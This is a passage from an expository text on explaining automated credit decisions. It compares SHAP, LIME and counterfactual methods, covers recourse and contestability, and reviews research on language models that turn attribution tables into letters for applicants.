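An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of switched and unswitched inputs. Three inputs have 8 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software usually samples them. Kernel SHAP, a common version, fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does, with weights chosen to recover the Shapley values. Faster algorithms can calculate exact values for models made of decision trees, and *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses this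 approach for surgical risks.

### The reference case can change the main reason

Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who has an income of 60 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.42 and one missed payment. That person scores 59.8 and also qualifies for the loan.

| | Compared with the applicant who scored 72 | Compared with the applicant who scored 59.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −30 |
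| Debt ratio | −16.5 | −1.8 |
| Missed payments | −27.5 | −10 |
| Total difference | −54 | −41.8 |

Both sets of shares are exact, yet the main reason for refusal changes from missed payments to income. The 15-point penalty also disappears from the second comparison, because the reference applicant incurs it too. As with the two scorecard averages that US rules allow, the choice of comparison determines which reason appears in the refusal notice. The bank should therefore choose the reference case before it sees the application, record it, and tell the applicant what it was.

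A SHAP explanation can change depending on which group a person is compared with. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compared one borrower with all applicants, with those who had defaulted and with those who had repaid, and obtained three different explanations.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a US refusal notice should use a reference case close to the pass mark, to show the applicant where they fell short. They examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The procedure uses a fixed reference case that the model would accept. This case can be near the pass mark, but the 2022 paper's illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each input.

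The applicant closest to the pass mark is not always the best reference. In the example, the applicant who scored 59.8 is the closer of the two, but comparing with that applicant hides the penalty. Many different people narrowly qualify, so a group of them may be a better reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that calculates exact shares against each of several real applicants who just passed, then averages the results. The paper cautions that exact shares do not show that the comparison was appropriate.

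#### Filling in the absent inputs

SHAP often uses a whole population as its reference. To calculate the score when only some of the person's inputs are present, the software fills in the others with values from members of that population and averages the outputs. It can fill in the missing inputs in two ways.

Marginal SHAP draws the missing values from everyone, whatever the person's other inputs. This can create impossible applicants, such as someone with no debt and large monthly repayments. Conditional SHAP draws only from people who match the person on the inputs that are present. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can give a share to an input the model never uses. For example, the fictional bank's formula doesn't use time in the job, but if long-serving employees tend to earn more, knowing how long an applicant has been in the job changes their expected score, so conditional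 SHAP gives that input a share.

According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but the most common software uses the marginal version. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The marginal version suits a refusal notice better, because the notice must name factors the lender actually scored.

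Even then, a share does not show that an input is related to default. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP and several other methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. For example, a bank's income figures might include a travel allowance that is unrelated to repayment. A model that subtracts the allowance will predict better, so the allowance gets a negative share. The attribution describes the model correctly, but a validator would be wrong to conclude that people with travel allowances default more often.

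### Methods and reruns that disagree

In the best-known study of disagreement between explanation methods, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a refused loan where a bankruptcy pushed the decision towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

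Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network with seven inputs about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods tended to disagree more with more inputs and more complex models, although LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to people with machine learning experience. In 86% of responses, these people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

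More recent results on credit data are similar. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, but LIME's top input ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Some disagreements between LIME and SHAP involve no error by either method and arise only because people label both results "importance". LIME estimates how much the model's score changes as an input changes, while SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score and divides it among the inputs. If an applicant's income equals the reference income, SHAP gives income a share of zero, but LIME can still correctly estimate that each extra thousand of income adds a point.

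A single method can give different explanations for the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same applicant with the same trained model, changing only the random sample of 100 people used as the reference population. In one case from a German loan dataset, the top three reasons for refusal were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, the state of the current account and credit history in the second. The model refused the applicant with high confidence, so a borderline decision does not explain the difference.

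Hwang and colleagues found that such changes were widespread across four datasets and several kinds of model. On the larger datasets, rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanation more than retraining the model did. Summarising the reference population as a few typical profiles made the runs more consistent, but the resulting explanation could differ sharply from one based on the full population.

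#### Changing how the data are recorded

An explanation can also depend on how staff prepared the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that grouping values into ranges could make an input such as age look more or less important. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) extended this work by asking whether the changes were larger than the random variation between runs.

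Patel trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Without changing the model, he then explained the same 120 predictions before and after replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. He tried six sets of bands. SHAP's share for age changed by more than the random variation under all six, while LIME's coefficient did so under only two. LIME was not more reliable, however, because its results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs.

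For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the share SHAP attributed to age changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. But the ranking of the inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. This kind of change would therefore alter a refusal notice that quotes exact percentages, but usually not one that lists the top three factors.

### Models that hide discrimination

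Attributions are weak evidence that a model does not discriminate, especially if its owner wants to conceal something. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided real cases from three datasets by race or gender alone, and found that LIME and SHAP could make these models look harmless. A regulator should therefore not accept attributions in place of a comparison of the model's decisions across groups.

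### What complete and linear attributions cannot establish

Reducing the applicant's debt ratio from 0.45 to 0.40 would add 18 points, because it would remove the penalty. But the ratio's share is only −1.8 when the bank compares the applicant with the person who scored 59.8, so someone who saw only that share could wrongly conclude that paying off debt would make little difference.

Even the sign of a share can mislead. If the reference applicant had an income of 70 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.50 and one missed payment, the refused applicant's debt ratio would have a share of +3. Their debt would count in their favour, although reducing it would still raise their score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which changing the reference population moves an input's share from −3 to +12, even though the model stays the same and increasing the input slightly would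 lower the score in both cases.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output for the reference case. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural network's rates of change along a path from the reference case to the person.

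The theorem concerns someone who has only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular person, for example whether increasing an input slightly would raise or lower the score. Suppose the model could be any of a sufficiently varied class, such as neural networks of reasonable size. If a rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to answer "raises" at least 80% of the time when that is correct, it cannot also be guaranteed to answer "lowers" more than 20% of the time when that is correct. Someone could do as well without the attributions by answering "raises" at random 80% of the time and "lowers" otherwise.

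The proof uses the fact that complete attributions depend on the model's behaviour at the reference case, which may be very different from the person's case. Changing the model's behaviour elsewhere can give an input any share, even if the model stays the same for cases close to the person's. Two models can therefore give an input the same share even though they respond in opposite ways to small changes in it.

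This does not mean that SHAP calculates its shares wrongly. The theorem does not apply to models known to be linear, because attributions reveal their behaviour correctly. It also describes the worst case, and attributions could be more reliable for models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to small changes in that input.

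SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and two methods based on the model's local rate of change did much better on some tabular tasks, which makes sense because the questions were about small changes near the person, and those methods are designed to measure the effects of such changes. On images, they were no better than guessing.

Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. For models whose output changes only gradually, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90% of cases where a small change to ten inputs matters, with no false alarms. The fictional bank would need only one run to answer its applicant's question about debt.

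### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A different limit applies to lists of which inputs matter most to a model overall. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. (They describe Bilodeau's theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

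Income and debt ratio often carry much of the same information, so one model may rely more on income and an equally good model more on debt ratio. A ranking of the two features must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and they also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

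Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the attributions, which reduces reversals to below 1% but reports ties between interchangeable inputs. This is useful for a validator who wants to know which inputs tend to matter. It is less suitable for a refusal notice, which has to describe the model that refused the loan, because the other 24 models had no part in that decision. The bank could avoid this problem by basing its decisions on the average of the 25 models' scores. The explanation would then match the decision, because SHAP's attributions for the averaged score are the average of its attributions for the separate models.

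### Benchmarks with known answers

With real data, nobody knows the correct attribution, so it is hard to tell which method is best. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, therefore generated artificial data from known formulas. Each dataset had 20 inputs, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and compared five methods, including his new method, AGOP-IxG. The first three columns of figures show how well each method ranked the inputs, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how much importance each method gave to irrelevant inputs.

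| Method | Linear formula | Non-linear formula | Formula with joint effects | Importance given to irrelevant inputs, joint effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 53% |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 63% |

LIME fits a straight line, so it suits the linear formula, where it was the best of the five methods at identifying the five inputs that mattered. It was the worst of the five on the other two formulas. SHAP was narrowly the best at identifying the relevant inputs of the non-linear formula. When there were joint effects, even the best method gave 40% of the importance to irrelevant inputs.

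AGOP-IxG's lead depends partly on the definition of a correct attribution. For the two harder formulas, Katakam defined this as each input multiplied by the formula's local rate of change. His own method does something similar with the model's rate of change, so the test may favour it over SHAP, which measures something else. Other benchmarks make comparable choices. For instance, *XAI-Units* (2025) defines its correct answers relative to a reference case.

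The advantage disappeared on real data. Katakam removed the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy fell. On a credit-default dataset, LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third. On an income dataset, Integrated Gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last. The differences were all small, so the test gives a bank little reason to prefer any of the five methods for ranking inputs overall, and it does not show which would best explain a single refusal.

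### What careful use can fix

Defenders of attributions can reply that many of these failures come from careless use. The reasons in Hwang and colleagues' study were unstable because SHAP sampled at random, and a bank can avoid this by fixing the reference case and calculating the shares exactly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* sorts the inputs into six groups, so the exact calculation takes only 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant. Grouping loses some detail. If a group covers everything about credit cards, its share does not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

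Attributions are also useful for finding faults, where an occasional error does less harm. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers. By an accident of the dataset, 99% of the training messages containing that word were about atheism. A developer who sees such an explanation can check the data and retrain the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) similarly treats attributions as signals to use alongside other tests. It also proposes training models so that different methods agree about them, but methods that agree can still mislead.

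*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution depends on choices such as which reference case to use and what an absent input means, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If a bank made and recorded these choices in advance, it could not switch to whichever explanation was most convenient for a particular applicant.

These measures don't turn a share into advice about what to change, rule out discrimination or settle how to treat joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP gives each of the two combined factors 2 points, so a notice limited to two reasons would name the late payments and the applications. Yet correcting either the credit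 history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either factor, whereas SHAP would divide it equally between them. US rules do not specify which approach a lender should use, so the lender has to choose one and be able to defend it.

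## Counterfactual explanations and the evidence needed to contest a decision

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan, which attribution scores do not. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions. In its example, a lender turns down someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Software can find such counterfactuals by trying altered inputs, so the lender does not have to explain how the model works internally. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's highest court tentatively suggested that a counterfactual could be a sufficient explanation.

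The fictional bank's applicant scored 18 and needed 50. Any one of these changes would have brought approval:

- no missed payments, which gives a score of 53
- a debt ratio of 0.166 or less
- an income of 62 thousand.

All three statements are true, but they are not equally useful. The applicant cannot undo past missed payments but might be able to pay off debt, although they would have to reduce it from 13.5 thousand to about 5 thousand. The bank chooses which statement to print, and so decides whether the applicant learns anything they can act on.

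Someone also has to run the model on the altered input to confirm that the decision changes. Language models are poor at predicting which changes would reverse their own decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that only 36.30% of the minimal changes the models proposed for an income dataset would have done so.

### Choosing the nearest alternative

Wachter and colleagues say that an ideal counterfactual changes the person's data as little as possible. Their software looks for the altered data x′ that minimises

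λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, y′ is the target score and d measures distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the software raises λ until the score is close enough.

An extra thousand of income is a small change, but adding 1 to a debt ratio is an enormous one, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the median value. They then add up the results:

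d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to understand.

If the MAD is 0.10 for the debt ratio and 1 for missed payments, the fictional applicant's nearest alternative depends on how much incomes vary among the bank's applicants.

| Change that brings approval | Distance if the MAD of income is 15 thousand | Distance if it is 5 thousand |
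|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Debt ratio of 0.166 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Income of 62 thousand | 2.13 | 6.40 |
| Income of 44 thousand and debt ratio of 0.40 | 1.43 | 3.30 |

If incomes vary widely, the nearest alternative is a moderate pay rise combined with a small reduction in debt, but if incomes are similar, it is a clean payment history, which the applicant cannot obtain. The median absolute deviation (MAD) also cannot serve as the scale for missed payments if more than half of applicants have none, because it is then zero and the bank has to choose another.

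Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unweighted squared distance, the counterfactual for an average prediction required a grade average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white.

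Because the nearest alternative may not be the most helpful one, Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

### Changes that are impossible

Recourse means taking steps to get a different decision later, so software that recommends those steps needs rules for which changes are possible. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give examples of such rules: a person cannot change their age at will, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history means an older person.

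Cheon and colleagues applied restrictions like these to three public credit datasets and counted how many refused applicants could still get approval.

| Dataset and model | No route to approval | One change is enough | Several changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| Home-equity credit, boosted trees | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German loans, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
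| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |

In their proof of concept, also on home-equity borrowers, Davis, Lo and colleagues found changes for 99% of people. Such figures depend heavily on the model and which changes the researchers allow. A bank should therefore run this test on its own model before it promises applicants advice.

Cheon and colleagues also tested refusal letters that list the four most important factors. For the logistic regression on home-equity data, 77.3% of the letters based on SHAP and 92.7% of those based on LIME listed no single factor that the applicant could change to get approval. Much of this was unavoidable, because 59% of these applicants had no such factor. But the SHAP letters listed one for only about 55% of the applicants who did have one.

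Their alternative is to calculate each input's responsiveness, the share of permitted changes to that input that would bring approval. Suppose the fictional applicant's debt ratio can only fall from 0.45, and every lower value counts equally. The ratio can then range from 0 to 0.45, and values up to 0.166 bring approval, so its responsiveness is about 37%. The responsiveness of missed payments is zero.

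Even a factor that could change the decision can mislead an applicant if the letter doesn't say how far to change it, or in which direction. In one of their models, an applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below 50.4%. Another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, would have had to earn at least 581 less to be approved if only their income changed. These statements describe the models accurately, but a lender that finds such behavior should repair its model before advising anyone.

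### Changes that affect other inputs

The statement that the fictional applicant needs an income of 62 thousand assumes that the debt ratio stays at 0.45. But the ratio is debt divided by income, so it falls when income rises. If the debt remains 13.5 thousand, an income of 40.2 thousand is enough, because the ratio drops to 0.336, the combined penalty disappears and the score just reaches 50. The counterfactual is true of the formula, but an applicant who used it as advice would aim for a pay rise three times as large as necessary.

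*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) reports the general objection that counterfactuals tell people "where they need to reach but not how to get there". Good advice needs a causal model, which describes how changing one thing affects others. Such a model is hard to build, and its predictions can still fail. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that circumstances the lender never observes may differ between the original application and the next one.

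Missing data adds to the problem. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) tested methods on records with missing values. With one value missing, the median validity of the recommendations was 0.856 for methods designed to be robust and 0.713 for the others. With three missing, the medians fell to 0.703 and 0.589.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because they wanted to help people check their data. Changing one input at a time makes sense for that purpose. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, correcting the record does not change the applicant's income or debt. Learning that the bank would have approved the loan with no missed payments is valuable to an applicant who never missed one, even though it is useless as advice to someone who did.

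### Advice that expires

If the applicant pays off enough debt to reach the ratio of 0.166 that the bank named, their score will be 50, but the bank will refuse them again if it has since raised the pass mark to 52. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) showed that ordinary model updates can invalidate advice in this way. It also proved, under its assumptions, that the advice requiring the least effort is the most likely to fail, because it takes people only just past the pass mark, where a small change in the model can reverse the result. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposed a method that searches for advice that still works after the model shifts, and proved that the extra effort required of the applicant is bounded.

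Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of an employer whose model favours programmers with a master's degree or frequent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, and the retrained model ignores it. A degree is more likely to remain a useful predictor because people learn something by earning it.

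They compared three ways of choosing advice:

- A counterfactual explanation finds the nearest input that the model accepts.
- Causal recourse finds the cheapest action that will probably lead the model to accept the person, allowing for effects on other inputs.
- Improvement-focused recourse finds the cheapest action that will probably make the person qualified.

In a test based on college admissions data, retraining the model on data that included people who had followed the advice cut their acceptance rate by nearly 80% for the first two methods but made no difference for improvement-focused recourse. The drop was this large partly because König and colleagues made superficial changes easier than real improvements, as they often are in life. The main obstacle to improvement-focused recourse is that a lender has to know what makes people repay, and a predictive model does not provide that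 information.

The advice can fail even if the bank never changes its scoring formula. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, considers lenders and universities that can accept only a fixed number of people. Suppose the fictional bank has money for 100 loans, and exactly 100 applicants score at least 50. If another 40 follow its advice and reach 50, the bank has to raise the pass mark or choose among people who have done what it asked. Jabbari's method accounts for this by setting higher targets and, in one version, advising only some of the people who could reach them. More people succeeded with this method than when everyone aimed for the original pass mark, but those who tried had to put in more effort.

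A bank could protect applicants more simply by promising to apply the old rule to anyone who follows its advice within, say, a year. The bank would then bear the consequences of updating the rule. If it won't make that promise, it should describe its counterfactuals as statements about the past decision, not as advice.

### When the applicant thinks the decision is wrong

Recourse assumes that the bank was right to refuse and that the applicant has to change. In contestation, the applicant claims that the refusal was a mistake and wants the bank to reverse it. Researchers have studied contestation far less than recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, attribute this partly to a lack of precise definitions, and they propose some of their own.

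Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. Its decision can be correct in two senses:

- **Normatively correct:** the decision matches the fact that the bank cares about, which is whether this applicant would repay.
- **Epistemically correct:** the decision matches the applicant's true chance of repaying, given their true data. The bank should approve if P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ, where Y = 1 means that the person repays, x is their data and τ is the threshold, here 0.9.

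The bank doesn't know the future or the true probability of repayment, so its actual decision relies on a model's estimate and the data in its files, either of which can be wrong. A decision can also be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect, as when the bank approves an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying who then loses their job and defaults.

Both definitions measure the bank against its own aims, which gives the applicant an argument the bank should find hard to reject. But they don't cover every complaint. If a model used ethnicity to predict repayment accurately, its decisions could be epistemically correct and still illegal. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise such ethical objections but leave them aside.

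They rank four claims an applicant might establish, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether this person would repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's data justify | Incorrect data; disagreement among equally good models |
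| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for some similar case | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why explanations find errors only nearby

The table's two lower levels respond to the idea that people can recognise a bad decision by combining an explanation with common sense. For example, an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have helped can see that something is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this idea to Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas (2018).

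Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a model they trained on German credit data. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have approved them if they had asked for 38 more. It was only 68% accurate on test data in which about 70% of people were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The result is absurd, but it doesn't show that the refusal was the mistake. Perhaps the applicant was a poor risk, and the model would have been wrong to approve the larger loan.

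The proof uses a simple case to show that this can happen. Each person has one characteristic, x, between 0 and 1, and their true chance of repaying equals x. The lender should approve everyone with x above 0.5. But its model estimates the chance as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75.

A person at 0.20 is refused and learns that the model would have approved them at 0.26. They reason that people this similar should receive the same decision. They are right, but the model should have refused both, so its error is the approval at 0.26.

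At x = 0.60, LIME correctly shows that increasing x lowers the model's estimate. This conflicts with the correct intuition that increasing x should help, so some of the model's estimates must be wrong. At x = 0.55, for example, the model estimates 90% when the true figure is 55%. Every decision between x = 0.50 and x = 0.70 is still correct.

The Anchors method looks for a condition under which the model almost always makes the same decision. For a person with x = 0.55 whose loan was approved, the condition could be "x is between 0.25 and 0.75". A sound rule that people below 0.5 are poor risks conflicts with this condition and shows that the model is wrong to approve someone at 0.49, though it was right to approve the person at 0.55.

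In all three cases, the explanation is accurate and the intuition is sound, yet the decision about the person is correct. An intuition can also be wrong. For example, lenders may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt.

The proof shows only that a conflict with common sense does not guarantee that the decision about this person is wrong. The conflict can still make an error more likely, which may be enough to justify reviewing the decision.

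### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence about the person's own case that can justify reversing a decision.

#### Equally good models that disagree

Under the Rashomon effect, equally well-supported models can give the same person different decisions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. An applicant's result may then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed developers used in training.

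Suppose a bank repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices it has no reason to make one way rather than another. Of the resulting models, 35 would approve a particular applicant and 65 would refuse. If approval is correct, 65 models are wrong about this person, and if refusal is correct, 35 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about the applicant, provided the data are accurate.

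Disagreement among the models is a reason to doubt the decision, but it doesn't establish which decision is right. The guaranteed chance of error cannot exceed 50%, because it equals the smaller of the two shares. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since all 100 models may have learned the same mistake from the same data. If the models disagree strongly, it would be sensible for a person to examine the case or for the bank to seek more information. The bank has to choose the alternative models without looking at the applicant's file, or it could select ones that agree with its decision.

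#### Incorrect data

This is the most straightforward kind of evidence. In the example it is named after, the bank's own formula requires approval once the bank removes the false entries. To keep refusing, the bank would have to argue that its formula is wrong. The applicant needs to see the data the bank used and learn what the model would decide with corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs.

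#### Relevant facts the model ignored

A teacher who suspects a student of cheating may change their mind after seeing dated drafts of the essay, evidence that the detection software did not use. A loan applicant might also have new evidence, such as a wealthy relative's agreement to guarantee the debt. The fictional bank's formula has no input for a guarantor, so its score of 18 can be calculated correctly and still lead to the wrong decision.

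To support the use of such evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that the best possible predictions from more information never produce more wrong decisions on average. But the proof counts all errors equally, and the result can fail when some errors matter more than others. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 85 of 100 applicants would repay. It approves them all and makes 15 errors. New information then splits the applicants into 50 who will all repay and 50 with a 70% repayment rate. The bank now refuses the second group and makes 35 errors, because 35 of them would have repaid. The decisions are still better by the bank's own standard. An 80% threshold implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one, so the total cost falls from 60 units to 35.

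A new fact, such as a guarantor, is hard to assess in practice because the bank usually has no model that includes it. Someone has to judge how much it matters, and the applicant will submit only favourable evidence.

### Grounds for review and grounds for reversal

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard of evidence. They require only enough information to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who could have got a loan by asking for 38 more has a good case for a review.

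The paper tests counterfactuals on three kinds of complaint. A counterfactual can strongly support a complaint of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant can show that they would have got an interview had they been white, they have a reason to demand a review, whatever the model's accuracy. This fills a gap left by Freiesleben and colleagues. But the person has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman who would also have failed as a white woman or as a Black man, but would have succeeded as a white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

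In another example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. This patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that has given him too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him by showing that the model relied on his diet, but it is his diagnosis that undermines the prediction. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the diagnosis is a relevant fact that the model ignored.

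Counterfactuals are least efficient at revealing data errors. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose debt ratio the bank has recorded incorrectly. She will notice the error only if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio, so showing her the record would be easier. Wachter and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that when an organisation holds tens of thousands of items about a person, a counterfactual can suggest which ones to check first.

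Data errors are also the best argument against relying on explanations and common sense alone. "Your missed payments lowered your score" sounds sensible even when the payments belong to someone else. The fictional bank's sudden 15-point penalty above a debt ratio of 0.40 may look suspicious but not be a mistake. People can use common sense to spot strange rules, but many wrong decisions come from applying ordinary rules to false or incomplete facts. An explanation combined with common sense can therefore justify reviewing a decision, but reversing it usually requires evidence about the person's own case.

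### Who chooses the counterfactual

In a dispute, the bank may not want to help the applicant find its mistakes. It could tell the victim of the namesake error only that an income of 62 thousand would have been enough. That would be true, but the applicant would not learn from it that the bank had recorded missed payments. Huang and Grote would reduce this risk by letting applicants query the model themselves, for example to find out what the score would have been with no missed payments.

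Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access, and both papers accept that it has drawbacks. Enough queries could let someone reconstruct a proprietary model or infer private information, so organisations would have to limit the number. Many applicants would also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who understand the model and the relevant law, which would help but make the process much more expensive.

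Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence in solely automated decisions. The argument is strongest for the data, which people have a right to see and correct, and for neglected facts, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. It is weaker for access to the model and for results from alternative models, because the regulation mentions neither. A bank that cannot offer either could still show every refused applicant the data it used and give staff the authority to consider new evidence.

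## Explanations written by language models

Someone has to turn an attribution table or a counterfactual into sentences that an applicant can read, and organisations increasingly use language models, AI systems that generate text, for this job. The fictional bank could use one in three ways:

- **Rewording.** The model receives a finished explanation, such as a SHAP table, and turns it into a letter. The letter may contradict the table, but a program can check for that.
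- **Explaining someone else's decision.** The model receives the lending rules and the application, and explains why the rules led to a refusal. Everything it writes may be true and still leave out a reason that the applicant needed.
- **Explaining its own decision.** The model reads the application, decides, and states its reasons. The bank has no table or rulebook to compare them with, so it can only test them by experiment.

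### Rewording another method's output

A common mistake is to get the direction of a factor wrong. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a language model received the four factors that mattered most to a credit decision, each marked as raising or lowering the applicant's risk. In the case the paper audited, the model wrote that three of the four raised the risk when they had lowered it. This is one case, and the model was tiny by current standards. But the paper also found that income raised the estimated risk for about half of applicants and lowered it for the rest, so no writer could infer its direction for a given applicant from general knowledge.

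The fictional applicant could receive a letter with the same mistake. SHAP counted their debt ratio in their favour when the bank compared them with someone whose ratio was higher. A language model might still write that high debt counted against them, because that is what people usually read about debt and loans.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested whether such mistakes affect some groups more than others. Five language models explained 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, using the top three SHAP factors and the person's data. Certain values in the data led the models to make plausible but false statements. Those values were more common in some social groups, so those groups received less accurate explanations.

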